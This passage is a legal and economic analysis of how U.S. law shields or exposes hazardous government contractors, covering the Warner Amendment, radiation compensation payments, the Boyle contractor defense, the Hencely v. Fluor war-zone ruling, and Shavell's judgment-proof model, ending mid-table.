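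The argument is reasonable for a decision such as how many monitors to hire, since the money could have gone to something else. It is much weaker for the failure to mention soap or stored feed. That advice would have cost almost nothing and was not secret, so the main reason against giving it was the risk of worrying people.

The rule also gives agencies a reason to keep their safety instructions vague. In the earlier rocket-fuel plant example, the town could probably recover from the government because the crew had skipped a mandatory inspection. If the agency had told the crew to inspect the tanks whenever it seemed sensible, the claim would probably fail.

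### The Warner Amendment

Many soldiers and civilians who had taken part in the tests sued the contractors, which had no sovereign immunity. In October 1984 Congress passed the Warner Amendment, which made the United States the only defendant in suits over radiation injuries from a contractor's work on weapons tests. It applied to suits already under way.

The contractors had little money at stake. *In re Consolidated United States Atmospheric Testing Litigation* (Anderson, 1987) explained that the government had indemnified most of them. But they told Congress the lawsuits brought them bad publicity and took staff away from research. Supporters of the amendment also pointed out that the government had ordered every test and chosen its time and place.

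That is a good argument for making the government the defendant, but not for also making it immune. Before the amendment, a plaintiff who beat a contractor in court would have collected from the government. Afterward, that plaintiff had to sue the government directly and overcome every exception in the FTCA. The amendment therefore protected the Treasury more than the contractors. Congress could have kept a remedy for the plaintiffs, as it had for people injured by the swine flu vaccine.

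The Ninth Circuit upheld the amendment in 1987. It held that nobody has a vested right to a tort claim before a final judgment. It also held that Congress needed only a rational reason to change the law, and it accepted sparing the contractors embarrassment as one.

The court then dismissed the claims under the discretionary function exception. The safety plans set limits on exposure but let the officer in charge exceed them when the operation required it. Someone exposed above the limit therefore could not show that anyone had broken a mandatory rule. Anderson also treated the failure to warn participants after the tests as a policy choice, because tracing and advising thousands of people would take a lot of money and staff. The government began such a program in 1977, at an initial cost of $6 million a year.

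Alice Broudy was one of the plaintiffs who lost. Her husband, a Marine major, took part in exercises near two Nevada tests in 1957 and later went to a Marine Corps medical center for health problems. Nobody there told him that his exposure might be dangerous. Doctors diagnosed him with lymphatic cancer in 1976, and he died the next year. The court also rejected her malpractice claim because she had filed it with the Department of Energy instead of the Defense Department.

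The Supreme Court declined to hear either this case or *Allen*, according to LSU's *Atomic Fallout Cases*. Because the Warner Amendment covers only weapons tests, people who lived near Hanford could still sue the companies that had run it.

### Fixed payments since 1990

Congress responded with the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. The Justice Department's *Radiation Exposure Compensation Act* (2014) explains that claimants need only a listed disease and proof that they lived or worked in a listed place for long enough. They do not have to prove that radiation caused their illness. The Congressional Research Service's *The Radiation Exposure Compensation Act (RECA)* (2026) sets out the current rules.

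| Group | Required exposure | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Downwinders | Usually one year during the testing period in Utah, Idaho, New Mexico, or parts of Arizona and Nevada | $100,000 |
| Test participants | Work at or near an atmospheric test, or related work such as cleaning up ships | $100,000 |
| Uranium workers | Usually one year between 1942 and 1990 in one of 11 states | $100,000 |
| People who lived, worked or went to school near Manhattan Project waste | Two years in a listed zip code in Alaska, Kentucky, Missouri or Tennessee | At least $50,000, or $25,000 to survivors |

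A downwinder's leukemia must have begun at least two years after exposure, and other listed cancers at least five years after. The government reduces the payment by anything the claimant has received from a lawsuit over the same illness.

The program stopped taking claims in June 2024, when Congress let it lapse. Congress revived it on July 4, 2025, as part of a large budget law. That law added the waste category, covered more places, and raised the payments to downwinders from $50,000 and to test participants from $75,000. From 1990 to August 2026, the program awarded more than $3.3 billion on almost 52,000 claims.

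The expansion brought in many new claims. In *AWARDS TO DATE 04/16/2026* (2026), the Justice Department counted 25,095 since the revival, more than half of them over Manhattan Project waste. It had approved 3,246 and denied one. The Justice Department (2026) announced that by November 17 people had filed over 67,000 claims and it had approved over 14,000 of them for more than $1 billion.

Nearly 50,000 claims were still pending in October, according to WBAP's *Nearly 50,000 Nuclear Exposure Claims Pending As DOJ Approves $859M* (2026). At the average pace since April, the Justice Department would need more than two and a half years to approve that many. But if it doesn't decide a complete application within 12 months, the claimant wins automatically under the law.

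The program will expire again at the end of 2027 unless Congress extends it. *A Major New RECA Expansion Bill Is Here* (Obee, 2026) describes a bill introduced in August 2026 that would extend and expand the program.

### Fixed payments and tort damages

Fixed payments are faster than lawsuits once a program exists. The *Allen* plaintiffs spent almost eight years in court before losing on appeal. But Congress did not create the payment program until 39 years after the first Nevada test. Karlene Hafen, whose mother won $250,000 at trial and lost it on appeal, died of leukemia in 1956 at 15 or younger.

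The payments are smaller than a winning plaintiff's damages but go to far more people. Across the 23 bellwether claims that Jenkins fully decided, including the losing ones, his awards average about $116,000 before lawyers' fees. The program first offered downwinders less than half of that. It now pays $100,000, but prices have roughly tripled since his 1984 decision. People with lymphoma or cancer of the colon, stomach, lung or pancreas can now collect, although claimants with those illnesses lost in court.

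The program also pays many people whose cancers fallout did not cause. That is a drawback, but nobody can tell which cancers those are, and a court spent 13 weeks trying to do so for only 24 people.

Neither system put much pressure on the contractors. The government paid everything the victims received, and the contractors risked little except their reputations, which the Warner Amendment helped to protect. The Commission ran the tests, set the exposure limits, measured the fallout and decided what to tell the public, so it was largely supervising itself.

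A lawsuit can at least reveal what went wrong. Jenkins heard 98 witnesses and admitted newly declassified memos, and his trial allowed the Commission's reassuring booklet to be compared with the manual Reynolds gave its workers. Officials who decide claims for fixed payments check the claimant's diagnosis and address, and have no reason to ask whether anyone was careless.

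## The government contractor defense and specifications written by the contractor

Most contractors lack the statutory protection that the Warner Amendment gave nuclear test contractors, but they can ask a court to reject a claim on the grounds that the government ordered or approved what they did. The Supreme Court created this defense in two cases, one about river dikes in 1940 and one about a helicopter in 1988. The defense is easy to justify when the company carried out a decision the government made, but harder when the company wrote the specification and an official signed it.

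### Doing what the government ordered

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), the government hired a company to build dikes that would redirect the Missouri River and make it easier to navigate. As expected, the river washed away about 95 acres of a farm. The owners sued the company and lost. The Supreme Court ruled that a contractor is not liable if the government had the legal power to order the work and the contractor stayed within its instructions. The owners could still have sued the government, which had to compensate them for the land it took.

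In February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court made this defense less convenient for contractors in *GEO Group v. Menocal*. GEO runs an immigration detention center in Aurora, Colorado. Detainees sued over two of its policies. One made them clean common areas without pay and punished refusal with up to 72 hours of solitary confinement. The other paid them $1 a day for jobs such as cooking. GEO argued that the government had ordered both policies. The trial judge found GEO had developed them itself and gone far beyond its contract. GEO tried to appeal before trial.

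All nine justices agreed that the contractor had to wait to appeal. Justice Elena Kagan explained that *Yearsley* lets a contractor defend itself by showing that it acted lawfully, whereas an immunity would spare it a trial even if it had broken the law. The federal government took the detainees' side on this question. A contractor that claims to have followed orders may now have to hand over documents and go through a trial before an appeals court considers the defense. The detainees sued in 2014 and were still waiting for a trial.

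### The helicopter hatch

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) arose from the crash of a Marine helicopter off Virginia Beach in April 1983. David Boyle, the copilot, survived the impact but drowned because he could not get out. His father sued Sikorsky, the division of United Technologies that had built the helicopter. He argued that the escape hatch opened outward, so water pressure held it shut, and that other equipment blocked the handle. He also blamed a faulty repair. A jury awarded him $725,000 without specifying which claim it accepted, but an appeals court reversed.

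Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for five justices, held that federal law can displace state tort law in such a case, even though Congress had passed no statute on the subject, but only if the two seriously conflict. Boyle's father claimed that Virginia law required a different hatch, while the contract required the hatch in the drawings. There would be no such conflict if the government ordered an air conditioner by its cooling capacity, because the manufacturer could add a safety feature and still fulfill the contract. The government would also have little interest in the hatch if it had bought a stock helicopter by model number.

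The appeals court had based the defense on the *Feres* doctrine, which bars members of the military from suing the government over injuries connected with their service. Scalia thought this would protect contractors too much in some cases, such as that of the stock helicopter, and too little in others, such as when civilians sue the maker of a fighter jet over its noise. He relied instead on the discretionary function exception. Choosing a military design often means trading safety against combat effectiveness. The government is immune for that choice, but a suit against the manufacturer would let a jury review it anyway.

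A contractor has the defense if it meets three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The contractor warned the government of any dangers in using the equipment that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions limit the defense to features that a government officer considered. Scalia added the third because a contractor would otherwise have a reason to hide a danger, since reporting it might disrupt the contract and hiding it would create no liability.

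He sent the case back so that the appeals court could clarify whether it had decided a factual question that belonged to a jury. If Sikorsky had the defense, the family would recover nothing on its claim about the hatch, because *Feres* also barred a claim against the government, which the farm owners in *Yearsley* could have sued.

### Prices and second-guessing

The defense is easiest to justify when the government deliberately accepted the risk in a design. Suppose the Marines order 200 helicopters with a lighter hatch, knowing that it is harder to open under water, because they need the weight for armor. If the manufacturer expects to pay $20 million in damages over the life of the fleet, it will add $100,000 to the price of each helicopter or refuse to build them. At the higher price, the government would be paying for a decision that Congress had protected from lawsuits. Juries would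 also be judging whether the armor was worth the risk, which they are badly placed to do.

Justice William Brennan, who dissented with two colleagues, doubted that holding contractors liable would cost the government money overall. Liability encourages a manufacturer to prevent any injury that costs less to prevent than to compensate, and the government benefits when fewer of its pilots die. He also pointed out that the Court had let contractors pass other costs on to the government through their prices without displacing state law. Since 1979, Congress had considered at least six bills to indemnify contractors or limit their liability and had passed none.

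Brennan's argument is much stronger when a design flaw is a mistake than when it is a deliberate choice. If nobody noticed that the hatch would jam, a jury would not be second-guessing a military judgment, and the threat of damages would give the manufacturer a reason to check. He feared that the defense would cover such mistakes because a procurement officer's approval might be "no more than a rubber stamp."

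The argument about prices also depends on the contract. A company that has already agreed to a fixed price cannot raise it when a jury awards damages years later. Hercules, for example, could not make the government reimburse its Agent Orange settlement. It could only try to recover the money by charging more on later sales, and competitors without the same liability might have undercut it.

### A box marked "approved"

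Five Navy divers died aboard the submarine USS Grayback in January 1982 when a vacuum formed in a chamber they were draining. The valve that let in air was not fully open. According to *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp* (1986), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas, the diver at the controls had reported the valve open before he began draining the chamber. The only indicator of the valve's position was a metal tab, which was underwater and out of sight.

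The Navy's requirements for converting the submarine ran to 339 pages, but only two pages and a diagram dealt with the chamber. General Dynamics turned these into 71 pages of working drawings. A government employee signed each drawing in a box marked "approved." The Navy then used the chamber for 13 years without conducting a formal safety review of its design.

In *Trevino v. General Dynamics Corp.* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld a judgment against General Dynamics. The trial judge had attributed 80 percent of the fault to the company and 20 percent to the Navy. Officials do not have to write the specifications themselves, as the Fifth Circuit repeated in a later case. But an official who accepts a contractor's design without evaluating it has made no decision for the defense to protect. The trial judge also rejected the company's claim to an indemnity under its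 contract, and the appeals court ruled that the case was the wrong place to decide that claim.

Four Fifth Circuit judges wanted the full court to rehear *Gloria Trevino v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1989). Judge Grady Jolly argued that Scalia had deliberately chosen the word "approved" when he could have required officials to select or evaluate a design. Jolly would have asked whether the drawings disclosed the feature with reasonable precision, and whether the officer who accepted them had the duty and authority to reject it on safety grounds.

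The table shows who would be liable under each test for a flaw the contractor did not know about. The entry "Nobody" applies if the government is immune, as it usually would be.

| What the official did | Fifth Circuit's test | Jolly's test |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the drawing without authority to reject it | Contractor | Contractor |
| Had authority to reject it but signed without evaluating it | Contractor | Nobody |
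| Evaluated the feature and missed the flaw | Nobody | Nobody |
| Evaluated the feature and accepted the danger | Nobody | Nobody |

The tests differ only in the second row, and the Fifth Circuit's answer is better. Jolly's test would excuse the company's mistake to protect a judgment that no official had made. Very little of the government's involvement concerned the chamber, though Jolly was right that 339 pages of requirements is a lot of involvement. General Dynamics had also departed from the Navy's instructions by putting the valve's control where the diver could not reach it from his station. The Supreme Court's narrow reading of *Boyle* in *Hencely* also supports the stricter test.

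### Exchanging drafts

A contractor can write the specifications and still use the government contractor defense if government officials examine them in detail. In *Harduvel v. General Dynamics* (1989), the family of an Air Force officer blamed his death on chafing wires in his F-16. A federal appeals court accepted the defense because Air Force engineers had reviewed the electrical design and the Air Force had held three formal reviews before production.

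The Sixth Circuit's *Tate III v. Boeing Helicopters* (1995) followed that decision. An Army Chinook helicopter had crashed in Kentucky while carrying a concrete block of nearly eight tons. The block lodged in a hillside, and one of the two hooks holding it would not release. Three of the crew died. Boeing had written the specification for the hooks in 1977, including the forward-facing position that the families blamed. The Army's reviewers changed parts of the specification, asked for the detailed drawing, and held a design review after receiving it. Some of their memos approved a feature in a single sentence, but the court found that the reviewers had closely examined the disputed features.

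Boeing had also warned the Army in 1977 that cargo might not release if it dragged on the ground, so the company met the third condition. But the families also claimed that Boeing had failed to warn the crew. The Sixth Circuit sent that claim back to the trial court, because an official who approves a design has not necessarily considered what to tell the people who will use it. To defeat the claim, Boeing would have to prove that the Army had approved the warnings too.

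Exchanging many drafts with officials does not help a contractor's defense if the officials never examined the feature that failed. Washington Group International had cleared an industrial site in New Orleans for the Army Corps of Engineers, and two levees near the site failed during Hurricane Katrina in 2005. People whose property flooded claimed that the company had filled its excavations badly and let water seep under the levees. The company had written the work plans, and the Corps had commented on them, asked for replies, and rejected one proposal as too expensive.

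The Fifth Circuit refused the defense in *In re Katrina Canal Breaches Litigation* (2010). The Corps had required the fill to be clean and free of debris but had not specified what it should be made of, and cost seems to have been the Corps' only concern. Its representative testified that he could not say for certain what was in the hole. The court did not decide whether the fill had caused the flooding.

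In a 2017 construction case, the same court accepted the defense even though the plaintiffs complained that the specifications lacked detail about some materials. According to Inside Government Contracts (2017), a law firm's blog, the government had closely considered the critical design choices. A contractor therefore cannot be sure in advance how much detail is enough. It can improve its chances by asking officials to evaluate the riskiest features and recording their answers. This review also makes the government more likely to notice a problem.

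### Agent Orange and the Army's earplugs

The defense matters most financially when thousands of people blame the same product. The manufacturers of Agent Orange had settled with veterans four years before *Boyle*. Other people later sued seven of the chemical companies that had supplied it, and the Fifth Circuit upheld a judgment for the companies based entirely on the contractor defense.

Agent Orange was a mixture of two herbicides, one of which contained dioxin, a highly toxic contaminant. The military had prescribed the mixture, so the companies that made it had a better claim to the defense than Sikorsky, which had helped design its helicopter. The companies still had to meet the warning condition. A manufacturer may know more than its customer about contaminants in its product, although Thompson, one of the suppliers, had claimed the opposite.

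3M could not show that the military had made a similar decision about the Combat Arms earplugs. Thousands of former service members sued 3M over hearing damage, and the company argued that it had designed the earplugs to military specifications, according to Lawsuit Information Center's *3M's Appeal of the First Earplug Bellwether Verdict*. Judge Casey Rodgers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida rejected the defense in July 2020. She wrote in *In re 3M Combat Arms Earplug Products Liability Litigation* that the evidence for it was insufficient.

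Seeger Weiss, a law firm for the plaintiffs, quotes her as finding no evidence that the Army had designed the earplug or approved specifications for it. The company had no design contract with the government, according to a legal commentary on Mondaq. The earplugs were therefore closer to Scalia's stock helicopter than to the hatch. 3M raised the defense again when it appealed the first verdict against it, and later agreed to pay about $6 billion to settle the litigation.

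The military was the customer in both cases, but the Agent Orange companies that won in court owed those plaintiffs nothing, while 3M paid billions. Much of the difference came from who wrote the product's specifications, which is a poor measure of how careful each company was.

### Whether the defense rewards not looking

The warning condition gives a contractor good reason to report a danger it has found but much less reason to search for one, because the contractor has to warn only of dangers it knows about. Brennan wrote that the defense would therefore apply however blatant or easily fixed a defect was, as long as the contractor had missed it.

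Suppose a new hatch has a 10 percent chance of a flaw that would lead to $30 million in damages. A $1 million test would reveal the flaw in time to fix it cheaply. Without the defense, a manufacturer that skips the test expects to lose $3 million, so it should run the test. If it is sure of the defense, it expects to lose nothing by skipping the test, while running it would cost $1 million and might reveal a flaw that the manufacturer would then have to report.

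A strict legal standard for government approval partly corrects this. If the manufacturer sees a 50 percent chance that a court will call the government's review a rubber stamp, its expected loss from skipping the test rises to $1.5 million, and testing is again worth the cost. The manufacturer may also want to protect its reputation, and under a cost-reimbursement contract the government might pay for the test. But a manufacturer that expects a thorough government review has less reason to test, even though officials reviewing drawings may miss a flaw that a test would reveal.

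Courts could instead require contractors to warn of dangers they should have known about. The plaintiffs in *Boyle* proposed a somewhat similar rule, under which contractors that played a significant part in a design would have had to tell the government about the design's risks and any safer alternatives reasonably known to them. Scalia objected that this would discourage contractors from helping with designs, because they would be at risk unless they identified every defect. His objection would be serious if contractors had to find every flaw, but a duty to run reasonable tests would demand much less. The defense would still cover the lighter hatch in the earlier example, because the Marines knew about the danger and accepted it.

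The government can also close much of the gap by requiring safety analyses in its contracts. After the Grayback deaths, the Navy began certifying its diving systems and requiring hazard and safety analyses during design, according to *Commemorating the 38-Year Anniversary of the USS Grayback Accident* (2020), published on EB Landing, a shipbuilders' website. A contractor that has to do such an analysis will know about the dangers it reveals, and must then report them to keep the defense. This works only if officials know enough about the product to ask for the right analysis. That is harder with a new technology that its developer understands better than the government does, such as an advanced AI model.

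## Lawsuits against contractors in war zones

*Boyle* gave contractors a defense for designs that the government had approved. In Iraq and Afghanistan, the military relied on companies for services such as interrogation and waste disposal. When people sued those companies, some courts allowed a broader defense. From 2009, a contractor working under military command could defeat a state tort claim even if it had ignored its instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in April 2026, in a case about a suicide bombing at an American base.

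### How contractors came under a government immunity

The combatant activities exception in the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) keeps the government immune from claims arising from combat by "the military or naval forces, or the Coast Guard." The exception does not mention contractors, and the Act excludes them from its definition of a federal agency.

In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, extended the protection to contractors anyway. Iraqis had sued Titan and CACI, which supplied interpreters and interrogators at Abu Ghraib prison, alleging beatings, electrocution and rape. The trial judge ruled for Titan but let the claims against CACI continue. On appeal, Judge Laurence Silberman, joined by Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, ruled for both companies.

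Under *Boyle*, state law is preempted only if it conflicts with what the government ordered, such as a particular escape hatch. Silberman thought that in wartime any state tort claim conflicted with federal policy, because Congress wanted to keep tort law off the battlefield. To block a suit, a company therefore had to show only that it was part of combatant activities and that the military kept command over them.

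In his dissent in *Saleh v. Titan Corp*, Garland (2009) pointed out that the detainees did not accuse the military of authorizing or ordering the abuse, and that no executive branch official had defended it. His objection is strong because the usual reason for barring battlefield lawsuits is to stop juries from second-guessing commanders, and on the detainees' account no commander had made the decision to abuse them.

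In 2014 the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia, South Carolina and three other states, adopted Silberman's test in a case about KBR, the company the Army had indemnified at Qarmat Ali. Military personnel and civilians had filed 63 lawsuits over impure water and smoke from KBR's open-air burn pits, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2018), a pro-business legal group. The court counted KBR's water and burn-pit work as combatant activity. But it could not tell how far the military had brought KBR into its chain of command, so it sent the cases back for more evidence, according to Nichols's summary in the South Carolina Law Review.

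The Fourth Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the plaintiffs' suits in June 2018, according to *Fourth Circuit Address "Political Question" Doctrine in Case against Government Contractor*, a post on the legal blog Gravel2Gavel. The court applied the political question doctrine, which leaves some decisions to the President and Congress.

Some other appeals courts gave contractors less protection. The Third Circuit let a suit over the death of a Special Forces soldier continue. The plaintiffs blamed the death on KBR's electrical maintenance of a building in Iraq. The Supreme Court declined to hear KBR's appeal in January 2015, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Kellogg Brown & Root Services, Inc. v. Cheryl A. Harris*. In 2021 the Second Circuit held that federal law displaces a claim only if the contractor's conduct can reasonably count as the military's own.

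### The $42 million verdict over Abu Ghraib

Three former Abu Ghraib detainees, Suhail Al Shimari, Asa'ad Al-Zuba'e and Salah Al-Ejaili, sued CACI in a case that began in 2008. They later avoided *Saleh* by dropping their state tort claims and relying on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 federal law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over torts that violate international law.

According to the Fourth Circuit's *Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology, Incorporated* (2026), the government hired CACI because the military had too few interrogators. CACI worried that many of the people it sent were not qualified. They formally reported to military officers, but the military did not supervise them adequately, and they told military police to abuse prisoners before interrogations. CACI's headquarters received reports of abuse in October 2003 and did nothing to stop it. The three plaintiffs claimed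 that CACI's interrogators had conspired with the military police who physically abused them, not that the interrogators had physically abused them themselves.

The first trial began in April 2024 and ended without a verdict because the jury could not agree. In November a second jury awarded each man $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million in total.

The Fourth Circuit upheld the $42 million Abu Ghraib verdict against CACI by a 2–1 vote in March 2026. The court rejected CACI's claim to share the government's immunity because CACI never showed that the government had authorized the specific acts, according to Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case*. CACI had also asked the government to cover the judgment, but the court held that the government was immune from that claim. That ruling would have left CACI to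 pay the detainees itself.

In June the Supreme Court ruled in *Cisco Systems v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for violations of international norms. It allowed claims only for three offenses familiar in the 18th century: piracy, violating safe conducts and infringing the rights of ambassadors. The detainees argued in response that CACI had behaved like pirates, pursuing profit through cruelty, without any government's authorization and in a place that no foreign government controlled, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I* (2026). On August 28 the Fourth Circuit reversed the judgment against CACI and ordered the trial court to dismiss the case.

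On November 30, the three men asked the Supreme Court to restore the verdict, according to *Iraqis Tortured at Abu Ghraib Ask Supreme Court to Restore Historic Verdict* (2026), a release by the Center for Constitutional Rights, which represents them. CACI owes them nothing unless they succeed.

### The bombing at Bagram

The military's "Afghan First" program required contractors at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan to hire as many Afghans as possible, to help the economy and stabilize the government. The military approved Ahmad Nayeb for work there although it knew about his past involvement with the Taliban. Fluor provided logistics at the base, and one of its subcontractors hired him to work in the vehicle yard.

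Base rules required Fluor to escort workers like Nayeb everywhere except at their work sites, and to keep them in constant view. Army investigators, whose findings the Supreme Court summarized in *Hencely v. Fluor*, concluded that Fluor's supervisors poorly understood who was responsible for him. Nayeb slept on the job and left his work area without a good reason, but Fluor did not discipline him adequately. He checked out tools he did not need for his work and used them to make a bomb on the base. Fluor relied on a sign-out system run by another Afghan employee instead of escorting him to the exit after his shift.

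In November 2016 Nayeb went undetected for nearly an hour and walked toward a Veterans Day race. When Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old Army specialist, tried to question him, Nayeb detonated his suicide vest. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17. It fractured Hencely's skull and left him permanently disabled. The Army concluded that Hencely had probably prevented a far greater tragedy. It also concluded that Fluor's complacency and lack of reasonable supervision were the main contributing factor to the attack.

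Hencely could not sue the government because of the *Feres* doctrine, which dates from a 1950 ruling. ROA (2026), an association of military reservists, describes that ruling as still controversial. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The trial court and the Fourth Circuit ruled against him and also held that he had no right to enforce Fluor's contract with the Army. Tort law was therefore his only way to hold Fluor to the Army's safety rules.

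### The Supreme Court's ruling

On April 22, 2026, the Supreme Court revived the lawsuit, with Justice Clarence Thomas writing for six justices. *Boyle* did not help Fluor, because the company could have obeyed both the Army and South Carolina law by supervising Nayeb properly. Thomas reasoned that the combatant activities exception protects the military's own decisions, so at most it could displace a claim over conduct that fairly counts as the military's own. He cited Garland's *Saleh* dissent several times.

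Thomas also noted that Congress could protect contractors by statute, as it had for nuclear weapons tests. Congress had sent claims by contractors' own employees to an administrative system but had made no similar rule for claims by soldiers. In 2008 the Defense Department warned contractors not to expect immunity for their own negligence, but the government nevertheless supported Fluor in court.

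### Alito's argument from the war powers

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Kavanaugh, argued that the Constitution blocked the suit. It gives Congress and the President the power to wage war, and it forbids states to engage in war unless an enemy invades or is about to. Alito concluded that a state may not use its tort law to regulate security at a base in an active war zone. He cited a 2000 case in which the Court struck down a state ban on buying from companies that did business with Burma, even though companies could have complied with both state and federal law. He did not argue that Fluor should be immune from every claim, and he left open whether Hencely could sue under federal tort law.

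Thomas replied that courts had long allowed lawsuits over wartime conduct. In 1804, for example, the Court held a Navy captain liable for seizing a Danish ship, even though he had acted on orders. Alito answered that such cases had not applied state law. The distinction is fair, but it means a soldier like Hencely would need a federal claim, and Alito did not identify one.

Alito also worried that a jury might have to judge the decision to let a former Taliban member onto the base, because Fluor has said it will blame the military. Commanders might have to testify, and the government might have to protect secret documents. The court might have to apply Afghan law, because the injury happened in Afghanistan. A contractor in a war zone might also hesitate to follow an order for fear of what a jury could decide years later.

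These costs are real, but Hencely claimed that Fluor had failed to watch Nayeb, and Fluor, not Hencely, planned to bring the Army's hiring policy into the case. If that were enough to stop a lawsuit, a contractor could often escape liability by blaming the military.

Alito had a stronger argument about who would pay. If a jury valued Hencely's injuries at $10 million and found Fluor 60 percent responsible and the Army 40 percent, Fluor could owe the full $10 million under South Carolina law, as Alito described it, because the Army is immune. Fluor would then be paying $4 million for the Army's mistakes. But blocking the suit would also excuse Fluor from paying the $6 million for its own mistakes.

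### Authorized conduct and silent orders

*Hencely* settles what happens when a contractor disobeys the military, but leaves other situations less certain. The table applies the Fourth Circuit's old test and the new ruling to the escorts at Bagram, assuming the military had command over Fluor's work.

| The Army's instructions | Old test | After *Hencely* |
|---|---|---|
| Required escorts, but Fluor left workers alone | No suit | Suit can proceed |
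| Did not mention escorts | No suit | Suit can probably proceed |
| Required escorts, but officers knew about the sign-out system and tolerated it | No suit | Unclear |
| Told Fluor to let workers leave alone | No suit | Probably no suit |

Thomas compared Fluor's contract to Scalia's air conditioner example in *Boyle*. The comparison suggests that a contractor is not protected when the government gives no instructions. But the Army had instructed Fluor, so the Court did not have to decide that question.

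In Bloomberg Law's *Battlefield Contractors Confront Risks After High Court Ruling* (2026), Alex Sarria, a lawyer at Miller & Chevalier, called the standard "unworkable" because the military asks contractors to support almost every part of a mission without always telling them how. His concern is reasonable for a company that has to improvise during an attack, but weaker for routine work such as electrical maintenance, where a contractor can take ordinary precautions without an order. Negligence law requires only reasonable care, and a jury can take wartime conditions into account.

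Tacit approval may cause more disputes. Robert Wagman, another contractors' lawyer, suggested to Bloomberg Law that Fluor try to show that the government had expressly or tacitly approved its performance. Under the Fifth Circuit's approach to *Boyle*, an official who signs a drawing without evaluating it has made no decision, which suggests that an officer's failure to object should not be enough.

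### Whether contractors now gain by following instructions

Contractors' lawyers disagree about how much the decision changed. *No Blanket Immunity on the Battlefield*, a client note from the law firm FBT Gibbons, calls the old shield "now gone," while Wagman said the decision "does not change anything." The Congressional Research Service reported in August that the decision also overturned the tests used by the D.C. and Third Circuits. Congress could restore the old protection by statute. Contractors can still raise the political question doctrine, although the Fourth Circuit rejected Fluor's use of it in 2024.

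The *Hencely* ruling came too late for the Abu Ghraib detainees, who had already dropped their state-law claims. The Fourth Circuit dismissed their case without mentioning the ruling.

The ruling gives a contractor that bears its own liability more reason to follow safety instructions. Suppose required escorts cost a company $400,000 a year under a fixed-price contract, and leaving them out adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of an attack that would lead to $60 million in damages. Under the old test, the company could save the $400,000 and owe the victims nothing. After *Hencely*, leaving them out would add $600,000 a year in expected damages, so the company should pay for the escorts. But if it saw a 50 percent chance of persuading a court that the Army had tacitly approved, its expected loss would fall to $300,000 and it would save money by breaking the rule, so courts need to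 be strict about what counts as approval.

The ruling also gives contractors a reason to ask for clear written instructions. This could improve safety if it makes officers think about a hazard before anyone gets hurt. It could also lead contractors to seek approval for the cheapest method from officers who have little time to consider it.

Liability will do much less to make contractors careful if the government agrees to pay the damages. David Panzer, who represents contractors, told Bloomberg Law that they may push for indemnities and will have to raise their prices if neither insurance nor an indemnity covers the new risk. It is not yet clear what insurers will charge. The standard clause for cost-reimbursement contracts already covers negligence, within the limits of available funds. Under such a contract, the government could end up compensating a soldier who is not allowed to sue it,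 while the contractor that broke the safety rule pays none of the damages itself.

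## Whether lawsuits and insurers make hazardous contractors more careful

A contractor that expects to pay for an accident has a financial reason to prevent one. In the nine cases so far, though, contractors have seldom paid much of their own money to the people they injured.

| Case | Who pays the injured | What the protection leaves out | Who monitors the contractor | What the injured received |
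|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act | Insurers and reactor owners, or DOE for its contractors | Damage above about $16 billion | NRC and insurers, or DOE | About $71 million for Three Mile Island |
| Hanford | Government | Nothing that affected the downwinders' lawsuits | The Army, then the Atomic Energy Commission | About $1.3 million, plus confidential settlements |
| Rocky Flats | Government | Criminal fines | DOE, the EPA and Colorado | $375 million |
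| Public Law 85-804 | Contractor's insurers, then the government | The contractor's property losses and the government's own claims, if senior managers misbehave | The military customer | No government payments reported for 2008–22 |
| Space launch | Operator's insurers, then the government if Congress agrees, then the operator | Willful misconduct | FAA and insurers | A few small insurance claims |
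| Swine flu vaccine | Government | Manufacturers' negligence or breach of contract | Federal health agencies | More than $73 million by 1983 |
| Nuclear tests | Nobody until 1990, then the government | Work other than weapons tests | The Atomic Energy Commission | More than $3.3 billion under the 1990 law |
| Government contractor defense | Nobody, if the defense succeeds | Dangers the contractor hid and designs that officials never evaluated | Military design reviewers | Nothing from the Agent Orange makers that won; about $6 billion promised by 3M, which lost |
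| War zones | Contractor, unless the military authorized its conduct | Conduct that broke the military's instructions | Military commanders | Nothing from the $42 million Abu Ghraib verdict, which a court reversed |

In all nine cases, a contractor could cause more harm than it would have to pay for. Most of the indemnities also cover ordinary carelessness.

The cases differ most in who monitored the contractor and what that party stood to lose. Private insurers have their own money at risk when a commercial reactor or a rocket injures the public. At Hanford, Rocky Flats and the Nevada Test Site, the agency that supervised the contractors also wanted the results of the work, and the Treasury paid for the harm. The contractors' own losses also differ, because a launch company loses its rocket in an accident, while a DOE contractor works in a plant the government owns.

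### A company that cannot pay for the harm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, modeled how much care a company takes when it could do more harm than it can pay for. The company spends *x* on precautions, and the chance of an accident, *p*(*x*), falls as it spends more. An accident would cause harm *h*, and the company has assets *y*. Under strict liability, a company that cares only about its average costs will choose the *x* that minimizes

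*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*h*, *y*)

The last term is the smaller of the harm and the assets, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. The cost to everyone, including the victims, is *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*. The two formulas match if the company can pay for all the harm. If it cannot, it ignores the part it would never pay for and tends to take too little care.

Suppose an explosion at the rocket-fuel plant would do $2 billion of damage. The table shows the operator's average yearly cost in millions of dollars, with the cheapest choice for each company in bold.

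| Precautions | Spending | Yearly chance of an explosion | $3 billion company | $600 million company | $60 million company | Any company with a full indemnity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
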